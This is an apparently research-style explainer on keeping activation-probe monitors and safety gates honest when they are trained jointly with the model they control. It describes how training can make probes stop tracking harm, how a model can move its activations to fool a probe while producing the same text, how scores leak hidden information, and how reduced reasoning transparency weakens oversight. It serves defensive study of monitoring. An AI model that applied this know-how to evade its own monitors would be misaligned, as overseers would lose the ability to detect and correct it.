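# Keeping an Internal Monitor Honest When It Is Trained Together With What It Controls

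## What an internal monitor is and how training can reach it

An internal monitor is a classifier that reads the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output and scores them for a named property, such as harmfulness or dishonesty. Developers of large language models use monitors to catch misuse, flag likely errors and decide how much computation an input needs. A monitor that measures its property well when it is first trained may stop doing so if the developer keeps training the model or trains the two together. The score can then track whatever helps the rest of the system perform well, even though it is still labeled as a measure of the original property.

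### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token. These vectors, called activations, encode the model's internal state, but a human reader can't interpret them because they are "lists of raw numbers" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

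The simplest way to read one property off such a list is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. The sum in the brackets is the logit, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Real activations have thousands of entries, but suppose one had only two, h = (2, −1), and a harmfulness probe had w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score about 0.82. The developer finds w and b by fitting them to activations from examples already labelled harmful or harmless.

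A threshold turns the score into a decision. The monitor flags this example at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. Each threshold has a detection rate (the share of harmful examples flagged) and a false-positive rate (the share of harmless ones flagged), and the threshold and its two rates make up the monitor's operating point. AUROC, the most common summary statistic, measures only ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. If two harmful examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

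Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increases. If raising a weight by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.02, the gradient for that weight is about 2, and the next training step lowers the weight. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead. The model writes a whole answer, a scorer gives it a number (such as 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

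Two more terms appear in most of the experiments. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps the model's original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. Training changes only those two matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence from original to trained is about 0.51. Developers often add KL divergence to the loss as a penalty to keep a trained model's outputs close to the original's.

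### What gates do in current systems

A gate is a monitor whose score decides whether, or how strongly, another component acts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one to guard Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing, with a running average over tokens so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final verdict is based on 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on production traffic, ending on January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Hired attackers made about 198,000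 attempts on the system and found one serious vulnerability.

The probe in this design determines whether the second classifier runs, so the second classifier never checks an exchange that the probe wrongly scores as harmless. When the second classifier does run, the probe still carries more than half the weight.

Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind that deployment. One version of the probe has two thresholds. Prompts scoring below the lower threshold pass as benign, prompts scoring above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges the rest. Consulting the language model on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

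Gates also serve purposes unrelated to misuse. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a probe that detects probable false claims triggers a step in which the model maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) studies models that run the same block of layers several times, with a gate that stops the computation once its accumulated exit probability passes a threshold.

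### Why developers use probes

The main reason is that a probe adds little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the text through a separate 4-billion-parameter Gemma needs roughly 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. Their full system, including its second classifier, uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run one dedicated classifier over all traffic.

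Developers were trying to avoid the overhead of running a separate model as a filter. In earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% overhead. They assume 0.1% for the two probes with the lowest overhead, an illustrative figure because the true one depends on confidential details of the model. A third probe adds about 3% because it appends a question about harmfulness to the prompt, which the main model has to process. That probe and the better of the two low-overhead probes detected requests about biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. At Google, Kramár and colleagues found probes with error rates comparable to those of prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the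 cost.

Probes can also give early warning, since a score is available before the model has written a word. For detecting hallucinations, however, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that the model's confidence in its own output did as well as a probe or better in every model above 410 million parameters. The paper therefore concludes that probes are especially useful when the decision has to come before any output, such as blocking a medical answer or fetching documents before the model starts to reply.

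A newer reason concerns the reasoning that models write out before answering, which overseers have relied on to catch problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey concludes that techniques that inspect activations directly have become more urgent. These techniques also become harder to cross-check, because overseers have fewer independent ways to notice that a monitor has gone wrong when the text reveals less.

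### An accurate monitor and an honest one

A monitor is accurate if its scores separate positive from negative examples on some test set. It is honest if its score still measures the labelled property at the threshold in use, whatever the main objective rewards. The main objective is the loss or reward that the whole system is optimized for.

A monitor can rank examples perfectly and still fail at its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, two harmful prompts have logits of 2 and 1, and two harmless ones have logits of −1 and −2. If further training lowers every logit by 3, the harmful prompts score −1 and −2 and the harmless ones score −4 and −5. AUROC is still 1.0 because the ranking is unchanged, but the monitor no longer flags either harmful prompt.

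Someone with fresh labelled examples could repair that monitor by moving the threshold. A change in what the score responds to is harder to repair. Suppose a gate labelled "harmful" now opens whenever the component behind it improves the model's predictions. If the component happens to improve predictions on the harmful prompts in the test set, the gate will pass the test but fail to open on harmful prompts where the component doesn't help.

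AUROC also gives almost no weight to the low false-positive rates at which deployed monitors operate. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces a thousand false alarms per million harmless prompts, but rates below that account for at most a thousandth of the area AUROC measures. Cunningham and colleagues, in their work on re-using representations, therefore computed the area on a logarithmic scale, over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

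In practice, too, a probe can rank examples well without having a threshold that works. On types of software weakness absent from its training data, the probe in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) scored a vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of pairs. That ranking is usable, but the probe has no calibrated threshold for calling a single function unsafe. The probe that Prasad and colleagues use to detect false claims reached an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, but at a fixed threshold of 0.7 it caught only 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's own output. By then the probe was running on the trained model's activations instead of the original model's, and a second probe marked the claims, so the figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from training.

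Thresholds can also fail without further training if the prompts get longer. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts. One of their probes, which takes a weighted average over tokens, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts, although neither the probe nor the model had changed. The probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, which suggests that the threshold was too high for long prompts. Showing that training made a monitor fail therefore requires testing it on the same prompts before and after training.

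### The four routes

Training pressure can reach a monitor's score in four ways, and the two-number probe from above is enough to show each of them.

1. The main objective updates the monitor's weights. This happens when a gate sits inside the system's computation, so that the gradient of the main loss runs into it. Imagine that the harmfulness gate switches on a cautious component that slightly worsens next-word prediction. Training might then cut the probe's first weight from 1.5 to 0.5. The same activation now gives a logit of −0.5 and a score of 0.38, and the gate stays shut, although no label for harmfulness has played any part in the change.

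2. The main objective changes the activations that the monitor reads. The probe keeps its weights, but the developer trains the model on something else, and the activation for the same prompt moves from (2, −1) to (1, −1). The score falls from 0.82 to 0.5. Any further training of the model can do this, even if nobody uses the score for anything.

3. The monitor's score becomes a loss, and its gradient enters the model. For a linear probe, the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation is just w. Training therefore has the exact direction in which to push: here, lowering the first number cuts the logit three times as fast as lowering the second. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) sets up its experiments this way. Each token adds a loss of max(0, 1 + logit), which vanishes once the logit reaches −1, a KL penalty holds the model near its original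 behaviour, and the gradient updates a LoRA adapter. Nothing in that loss mentions what the model writes, so a model can satisfy it by moving its activations and producing the same text as before.

4. The monitor's score becomes a reward or a label that selects behaviour. The model writes several answers, the probe scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely, or files them as the "preferred" answers in a dataset of comparisons. The model gets no gradient through the probe, only the outcome of the selection. An answer that fools the probe gains as much from this as one that deserves its score.

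Developers have already used probe scores in both of these last ways. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* lists earlier work that included the score in the loss to reduce toxicity, used it as a reward or penalty against sycophancy, deception and hallucination, or turned it into preference labels. The general worry is Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop tracking what it stood for.

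How training can reach a monitor depends on what the developer does with the monitor while the model trains. A frozen monitor keeps its weights. A refitted monitor is periodically trained again on the current model's activations, using its own labels. A co-trained monitor learns in the same run as the model, typically under a shared loss. The remaining option is to feed the trained model's text to a frozen copy of the original model and score the copy's activations.

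| Monitor during training | Main objective updates its weights | Main objective changes the activations it reads | Score is a loss with a gradient into the model | Score is a reward or label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Closed | Open | Open if the loss includes the score | Open if the developer uses it so |
| Refitted | Closed | Open between refits | Open if the loss includes the score | Open if the developer uses it so |
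| Co-trained | Open unless the developer blocks the gradient | Open | Open unless the developer blocks the gradient | Open if the developer uses it so |
| Run on a frozen copy | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open if the developer uses it so |

Running the monitor on a frozen copy of the model closes the most routes by which training can influence the monitor. The copy's activations for a given text cannot change, and no gradient passes from them through sampled text to the model in training. The text is the remaining route, since a model rewarded on the copy's scores can still learn to write things that the copy's monitor misjudges.

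A developer can also open and close routes during a single training run. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces the Ouro looped language models. A late stage of their training freezes the language model and trains only the exit gate, using the measured gain from each extra loop. During that stage, training the gate cannot change the activations it reads.

Training cannot reach a probe by any of the four routes while the model it reads is not being trained, but this holds only until the model's next update. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) proposes, among other improvements, training the guarded model to resist attempts to disguise harmful output, which would change the activations that the probe reads.

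## How the main objective changes what a gate responds to

When a gate scales another component's output during joint training, the main loss can update the gate's weights. This is the first of the four routes. What the gate learns to measure depends on how strong the main loss's gradients are compared with those from the gate's labels, and on whether the two point in the same direction.

### The task term and the label term

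Write the system's output as

y = f(x) + g(h)·v(x)

Here f(x) is the output the model would give without any intervention, and v(x) is the component under control, such as a correction that pushes the model toward refusing. The gate g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the activation h. Joint training minimises

L = L_main(y) + λ·L_label(g)

where L_label measures how far the gate is from its labels and λ sets how much that counts. Take the gate to be a linear probe, so that g = σ(z) with logit z = w·h + b. Let the label loss be −ln g on an input labelled harmful and −ln(1 − g) on one labelled harmless.

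The gradient follows from the chain rule. If the gate opens slightly, the output moves in the direction v(x), and the main loss changes at the rate s = ∇L_main(y)·v(x). This slope s is negative where the component helps and positive where it hurts. Raising the logit opens the gate at the rate g(1 − g). For the label loss the same factor cancels, leaving g − t, where t is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. Together:

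∂L/∂z = g(1 − g)·s + λ·(g − t)

The gradient for the weights w is this number times h. The first part is the task term and the second is the label term.

Harmfulness affects the gate's training only through the label term. The task term depends on whether the component lowers the main loss on the input, whatever the reason. An input without a label has no label term, so the main loss alone determines which way the gate moves. Labels are often scarce. If 1% of the training inputs have labels and the developer averages both losses over the whole batch, a λ of 2 has the same average effect as a λ of 0.02 would if every input had a label.

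The factor g(1 − g) partly protects a confident gate from the task term. It is 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5 and about 0.01 when the gate is at 0.99, so the task term affects a freshly initialised gate most and has little effect per step on one that already gives scores near 0 or 1. Small pushes in the same direction over many thousands of steps can still move a confident gate.

The main loss also leaves the gate's scale undetermined, because only the product g·v reaches the output. Halving g and doubling v gives the same y. This could happen during training without any visible change in behaviour, and a threshold chosen earlier on g would stop working.

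A hard gate, which is either fully open or fully shut, is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. This removes the task term, but it also prevents the gate from learning from the main loss. Developers who want the gate to learn use a workaround called the straight-through estimator, which brings the task term back. *DynamicGate-MLP* (Choi, 2025), for example, uses the 0-or-1 value when computing the output and substitutes the slope of the sigmoid when computing the gradient. Choi's gates exist to save computation, so the loss also includes a penalty on how far they open on average. Such a penalty pushes a gate toward closing on every input, harmful or not.

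### A gate that comes to detect difficulty

A small example shows how far the task term can take a gate from its label. Suppose that on a harmful input the intervention makes the model refuse, while the main objective is to predict text in which somebody complied. Opening the gate to g raises the task loss by 2g. With λ = 0.2, training minimises

2g − 0.2·ln g

The derivative is 2 − 0.2/g, which is zero at g = 0.10. The total loss there is about 0.66, compared with 2 for a fully open gate, which is the label's target.

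Now take a harmless input that is hard to predict, such as a long proof, and suppose that the intervention happens to improve the prediction, lowering the task loss by g. Training minimises

−g − 0.2·ln(1 − g)

and the derivative, −1 + 0.2/(1 − g), is zero at g = 0.80. The gate labelled "harmful" is now nearly shut on the harmful input and mostly open on the proof. It detects difficulty, or more exactly the inputs on which the intervention lowers the loss. Both inputs had correct labels the whole time.

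With λ = 2 the labels win. The derivative on the harmful input becomes 2 − 2/g, which reaches zero at g = 1. On the harmless input it becomes −1 + 2/(1 − g), which is positive everywhere from g = 0 upward, so the best value is 0. Between these two settings the gate passes through a stage in which it ranks the inputs correctly and still fails at its threshold:

| λ | Gate on the harmful input | Gate on the harmless input | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
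|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Misses the harmful input, flags the harmless one |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Misses the harmful input |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Both correct |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Both correct |

To fix this by raising λ, the developer would have to know the slopes, which here are 2 and 1. In a real system, the slopes differ from input to input and change as v trains. A λ large enough for most harmful requests may be too small for the ones where refusing raises the main loss most.

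The example also simplifies by letting the gate take its best value on each input separately, whereas a real gate uses the same weights for every input. Sharing weights can help, because training on labelled harmful prompts also holds the gate open on similar unlabelled ones. But it can also hurt, because the task term from a large amount of unlabelled text changes the weights that score the labelled prompts. I expect the harm to outweigh the benefit when labels are rare, but that depends on how similar the activations are.

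If λ is zero, the gate settles at the value that minimizes the main loss. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) derives this value for a system that repairs the safety of a model's weights. For each layer, the system computes a "surgical" correction and an "aggressive" one, and a gate sets how far to move from the first toward the second. The loss is quadratic in the gate, and the best gate value is proportional to the part of the correction still missing after the surgical step. The formula predicts gate values below one half in most cases, and the observed averages were 0.18 to 0.30. This works for that system because its gates read statistics of the weights and aren't meant to measure anything else. A harmfulness gate that settled in the same way would measure how much opening it would reduce the main loss, rather than harmfulness.

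### Halting gates in looped transformers

The most informative experiment on training a gate together with the states it reads comes from Popescu and colleagues, who published their study of looped transformers in July 2026. Their models run for up to six loops. The gate's outputs give a probability q_t of stopping at each loop t. If the gate gives a 50% chance of stopping every time, for instance, q is 0.5 for the first loop, 0.25 for the second and so on, with whatever is left going to the last. The joint loss is

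L = Σ q_t·ℓ_t + β·KL(q ‖ π)

where ℓ_t is the prediction loss if the model stops after loop t, and π is a fixed distribution over loops. No label marks the right loop to stop at. The KL penalty pulls q toward the same π for every input, so anything the gate learns about a particular input comes from the task term.

q_t determines where the model stops when it runs, and in this loss it also weights each loop's prediction loss during training. If the gate puts 5% on the second loop, the gradient from that loop's prediction loss is scaled to 5%. The gate therefore shapes the states it later selects from.

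Popescu and colleagues separated the two functions by training other models with fixed weights π_t in place of q_t. One geometric set of weights gives 30% to the first loop, 21% to the second and so on. These models have no gate during training, and afterwards they stop as soon as the gap between their two highest logits passes a threshold chosen on separate validation data.

The task was arithmetic modulo 23, with expressions of up to ten operations. The table gives the average number of loops each model needed to reach a given accuracy, over three random seeds.

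| Loop weights or prior | Training | Loops to 95% accuracy | Loops to 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Fixed weights, no gate | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Geometric | Joint, linear gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Geometric | Joint, two-layer gate | 3.58 | Not reached |
| Uniform | Fixed weights, no gate | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Uniform | Joint, linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Uniform | Joint, two-layer gate | 4.30 | Not reached |

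The comparison gave the learned gates an advantage, since each used its best-performing value of β while the fixed-weight models all used the same stopping rule. Adding a second layer to the gate didn't close the gap.

The learned gates assigned later stops to harder expressions, so checking only whether the gate tracked difficulty would not have revealed a problem. The problem was in the states, which no stopping rule can repair. In one pair of models trained with the geometric prior, the jointly trained model got 76.1% of answers right even when it ran all six loops, against 100% for the fixed-weight model.

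Popescu and colleagues also froze the trained models and fitted new gates on their states. On the fixed-weight models, the new gates came close to the accuracy of the last loop while stopping much earlier, so gates of this kind can represent a good stopping rule. On the jointly trained models, the new gates did no better than the original ones. This confirms that joint training had produced worse states, which refitting the gate couldn't fix.

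The effect was smaller on a second task, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. All the models reached about 99% accuracy. The fixed-weight models needed 1.2 to 1.3 loops on average, and the learned gates needed 1.4 to 2.4. Results varied enough between seeds that the smallest of these differences means little.

Results on the larger Ouro models are mixed. Popescu and colleagues tested the released models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on six benchmarks each and compared the built-in gate with the best simple stopping rule. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. In three other cases, the gate was at least as accurate and used fewer loops. Several accuracy differences were a few tenths of a point on a single run. Ouro is also a less direct test, because its training included a gate-only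 stage after the joint one, and nobody retrained the models with fixed weights for comparison.

These gates save computation rather than provide oversight. They don't track a labelled property, and when one fails, the result is wasted loops or wrong sums. The study therefore supports only the claim that a gate trained under the main loss can change the states it reads so much that a new gate fitted afterwards is impaired too. It doesn't estimate how far a harmfulness gate would drift, and because its loss has no label term, it can't show how well labels would prevent that drift.

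### A main loss that agrees with the label

In the two-input example, the gate shut on the harmful input because the intervention raised the main loss there. A developer can instead choose a main loss that the intervention doesn't raise on harmful inputs. *CLEAR* (2026) trains a safety gate jointly with the component it scales, a LoRA adapter on a frozen model. Each adapted weight matrix W becomes W + g·ΔW, where ΔW is the adapter's change and g is a score that a small network computes from the prompt's activations. The main loss covers only unsafe prompts, each paired with a safe response such as a refusal. Once the adapter has started to learn these responses, opening the gate should lower the main loss, so the main loss and the label should both push the gate open. On safe prompts, only the labels train the gate. This follows from the form of the loss, though *CLEAR* doesn't measure the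 two terms separately.

Two other features of the design help. All of the roughly 262,000 training prompts have labels, so the gate is never trained on the task term alone. The gate also takes its input from the frozen model with the adapter switched off, so training the adapter can't change the activations for a given prompt. The main loss can therefore change the gate's output only by changing the gate's own weights.

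During training, the average gate score rose on unsafe prompts and fell on safe ones, as expected if the labels still determined what the gate responded to. On Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 32.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 73.5%, compared with 66.7% with an always-on adapter and 75.1% for the original model.

However, good results for the whole system are weak evidence that the gate distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones. On the smallest model tested, with half a billion parameters, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 0.25%. Yet the gate's AUROC was only 0.78, and its average score was 0.09 higher on unsafe prompts than on safe ones. An adapter that is partly on for nearly every prompt could produce the same safety result. With 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.96 and the difference in average scores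 was 0.24.

Even when the main loss agrees with the monitor's objective, the score's meaning could shift a little. The task term pushes the gate open on harmful prompts that the original model would answer, but it is close to zero on those the model already refuses, because the adapter has little to add there. Among harmful prompts, the score may then partly reflect how much the model needs the adapter. This wouldn't matter much for switching the adapter on, but it would mislead anyone who read the score as a measure of how harmful a request is.

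*CLEAR* does report results with weaker gate losses. The full version adds a loss that trains the gate to score unsafe prompts above safe ones by a margin. In a run on Gemma-2-2B that kept only the basic label loss for the gate, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0% to 3.25%, and the refusal rate for safe prompts rose from 9.6% to 14.4%. Stronger supervision of the gate helped a jointly trained system, as the derivation suggests it would. But every version with a gate trained it jointly, so the results don't show how much joint training itself hurt.

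### Training the gate and the model separately

When the main loss conflicts with the labels, the developer can prevent the main loss from training the gate. Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) do this in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* for an adapter whose strength depends on a harm gate. They write that in joint training, the model is prone to suppress the gate to avoid the loss that safety interventions incur, the same effect the 2g term has in the example above. They therefore train the gate first, on labelled prompts, then freeze it and train the adapter without passing gradients through the gate. The gate reads layer 12 of a frozen model and the adapter sits in layers 16 to 31, so training the adapter doesn't change the activations the gate reads for a given prompt.

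Freezing the gate's weights would not stop the main loss from changing the gate's score if the layers below were still training. The gradient of the main loss would still pass through the frozen gate into the activations, along the direction w. The probe from the previous section has w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, and gives a score of 0.82 for h = (2, −1). If opening the gate raises the main loss at a rate of 2, the gradient on h is about (0.45, 0.15). A step of size 1 moves h to about (1.55, −1.15) and lowers the score to 0.68, so the gate begins to close even though its weights haven't changed.

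Freezing the gate also makes its mistakes permanent, and the second stage can hardly compensate for them. The gradient that trains the component v is multiplied by the gate's score g, so on a harmful prompt that the gate scores at 0.02, the adapter gets only 2% of the full gradient. Chua and colleagues add a constant of 0.01 to the score so that the adapter never switches off entirely, but that contributes very little.

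The reverse order is to train the model and the component first and fit the gate afterwards, so that nothing the gate learns can affect the states it reads. The component then has to train without the gate, either always on or at some fixed strength, as in the fixed-weight models of Popescu and colleagues. But fitting the gate later doesn't by itself make it respond to the right thing. Ouro's gate-only stage uses the gain from another loop as its target, which is correct for a halting gate. A harmfulness gate has to be fitted on labels about harm. If it were fitted on whether the intervention lowers the loss, it would fail in the way the two-input example describes.

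A third option trains the gate alongside the model, with a stop-gradient between them. This operation passes a number forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Applying it to the score makes the output f(x) + stop(g)·v(x) and removes the task term from the gate's gradient, leaving λ·(g − t). The main loss can then no longer change the activations through the gate. Unlike a frozen gate, this one can adapt as the model's activations change, provided the developer keeps supplying labels. A second stop-gradient, on the activations used to compute the label loss, prevents that loss from changing the model.

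*Practice Makes Fluent* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses this kind of separation to teach Ouro models to reach good answers in fewer loops. The model learns to match the final-loop predictions of a frozen copy of itself. The gate has its own loss, which adds a penalty for each loop to the disagreement between that loop's prediction and the model's current final prediction. No gradient from this loss reaches the model. In new worlds in Crafter, a survival game, models earned about the same number of achievements with a retrained gate (8.40) as with the old one (8.36). The retrained gate stopped after 2.66 loops on average, compared with 3.24 for the old one. A gate that isn't retrained as the model improves can therefore remain usable but stop later than necessary.

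Seo and colleagues' experiments also expose a weakness that stop-gradients don't address. The gate's target is the model's own final prediction, and training the early loops changes that prediction because all loops share weights. When they removed the penalty that keeps the final prediction close to the frozen copy's, achievements at the fourth loop fell from 7.12 before training to 6.31. The gate then chose stopping points that yielded 7.05 achievements, although always stopping at the third loop would have yielded 7.86. A harmfulness gate trained on human labels for fixed prompts doesn't have this problem, but one that takes its labels from the model being trained would. Seo and colleagues didn't run a version in which the gate's gradient enters the model, so their results don't show how much the stop-gradient contributed. Their gate is also designed to save computation.

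The methods differ in what they leave open to the main loss:

| Method | Gate's weights | Activations the gate reads | Gradient through the score into those activations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Open | Open unless the layers below are frozen | Open unless the layers below are frozen | *CLEAR*, with the layers below frozen |
| Gate first, then frozen | Closed | Open unless the layers below are frozen | Open unless those layers are frozen or the gradient is stopped | Chua and colleagues, with both precautions |
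| Gate fitted afterwards | Closed | Closed until the model's next update | Closed until the model's next update | New gates of Popescu and colleagues |
| Gate learning alongside, gradient stopped | Closed | Open unless the layers below are frozen | Closed | Seo and colleagues |

None of these methods blocks the fourth route, selection by reward. If an open gate tends to lower the reward in reinforcement learning, training will favour answers whose phrasing keeps the gate shut, even with a stop-gradient.

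### No direct comparison for safety gates

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares joint and staged training of the same safety gate. Chua and colleagues say they train in stages because joint training would suppress the gate, but they report no joint run that shows this. *CLEAR* trains jointly and reports no staged run.

The closest figures come from robotics. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that sets how strongly to steer a robot's model, for example toward moving faster. The robot completed 75% of its tasks when the policy started from the settings of a conventional feedback controller. When the policy started from random weights, the robot completed 65% and the steering was worse. The policy kept training in both cases, so the result supports using a good starting point but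 provides little evidence about freezing. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) also trains each steering gate alone first, with an anchor toward a tuned constant, then starts joint training from those gates so that neither dominates the other.

The missing experiment would train one gate design on the same data in four ways: jointly with the main model, before it and then frozen, after it, and alongside it with the gradient stopped. This would take fairly little compute with models of the size used so far. To catch a gate that responds to usefulness instead of harm, the test would need harmful prompts on which the intervention raises the main loss and difficult harmless prompts on which it lowers that loss. It would measure detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold fixed in advance. Fitting a fresh probe to each finished model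 would distinguish damage to the gate from damage to the activations. If the fresh probe detects harm well where the trained gate doesn't, joint training has changed only the gate's weights, and refitting will repair it. If the fresh probe also fails, but one fitted to the original model succeeds, the activations have changed, as they did in the looped transformers.

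## How jointly trained parts pass hidden information

Joint training can corrupt a gate even when the gate flags every input correctly. The score stays on the correct side of the threshold, but its exact value comes to carry information about the task, and the component that receives the score learns to use that information. Most of the evidence comes from interpretability research in which one network produces something a person can read and a second network has to work from it.

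### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and another that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical findings. A person can read the predicted concepts and correct them. For example, a radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is an artefact can change that value and get a new grade.

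Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the answer predictor learns from the true concepts and receives the concept predictor's outputs only when the finished model runs.
- In sequential training, the developer trains the concept predictor, fixes it, and then trains the answer predictor on its outputs.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once from the loss L = L_answer + λ·L_concept.

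The joint loss has the same form as the gate's loss in the previous section. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. The bird models, with λ = 0.01 for the joint one, had these error rates:

| Training | Species wrong | Concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
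| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 17.5% | 9.3%, using linear probes fitted afterwards |

Joint training closed about two thirds of the gap between the sequential model and the ordinary network, and it had the lowest concept error. These error rates make it look like the best way to build a bottleneck, but they don't show how much of the gain came from better concepts. Concept error measures only whether each prediction falls on the right side of the threshold, while the answer predictor receives the logits. Slightly better concepts may explain part of the gain, and the rest could come from information in the logits that has nothing to do with the named concepts.

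### Defining leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concept adds about the answer once the true concept is known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c is the true concept, and ĉ is the predicted concept. H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for something already known.

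Suppose c is whether a prompt is harmful, ĉ is a gate's score, and y is whether the component behind the gate improves the model's predictions. Half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones benefit from the component. After joint training, the gate gives these scores:

| Prompt | Component helps | Component doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Harmless | 0.2 | 0.1 |

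At a threshold of 0.5, the gate classifies every prompt correctly, and its AUROC is 1.0. Knowing that a prompt is harmful leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the component helps. The score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit, the most possible for a yes-or-no answer. If an operator raises the threshold to 0.85 to reduce false alarms, the gate will catch only the harmful prompts on which the component helps.

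Accuracy on the label therefore can't reveal a leak. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a different test. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. They then train one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predictions must contain information about the answer that the true values don't. Debole and colleagues applied this and other measures to models that learned their concepts from vision-language models instead of human labels, and found that accurate concepts often didn't score well on the other measures.

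### Predicting odd and even from absent digits

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that concept scores leak information even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task and the training is sequential. They took a standard set of images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They then trained a network to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the correct answer was always no. Next, they froze that network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true concepts are useless for this, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

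This happens because the network outputs a probability rather than a plain "no", and that probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Images in different places get slightly different scores, so the scores preserve part of the layout of the data. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues defined by random boundaries also leaked information.

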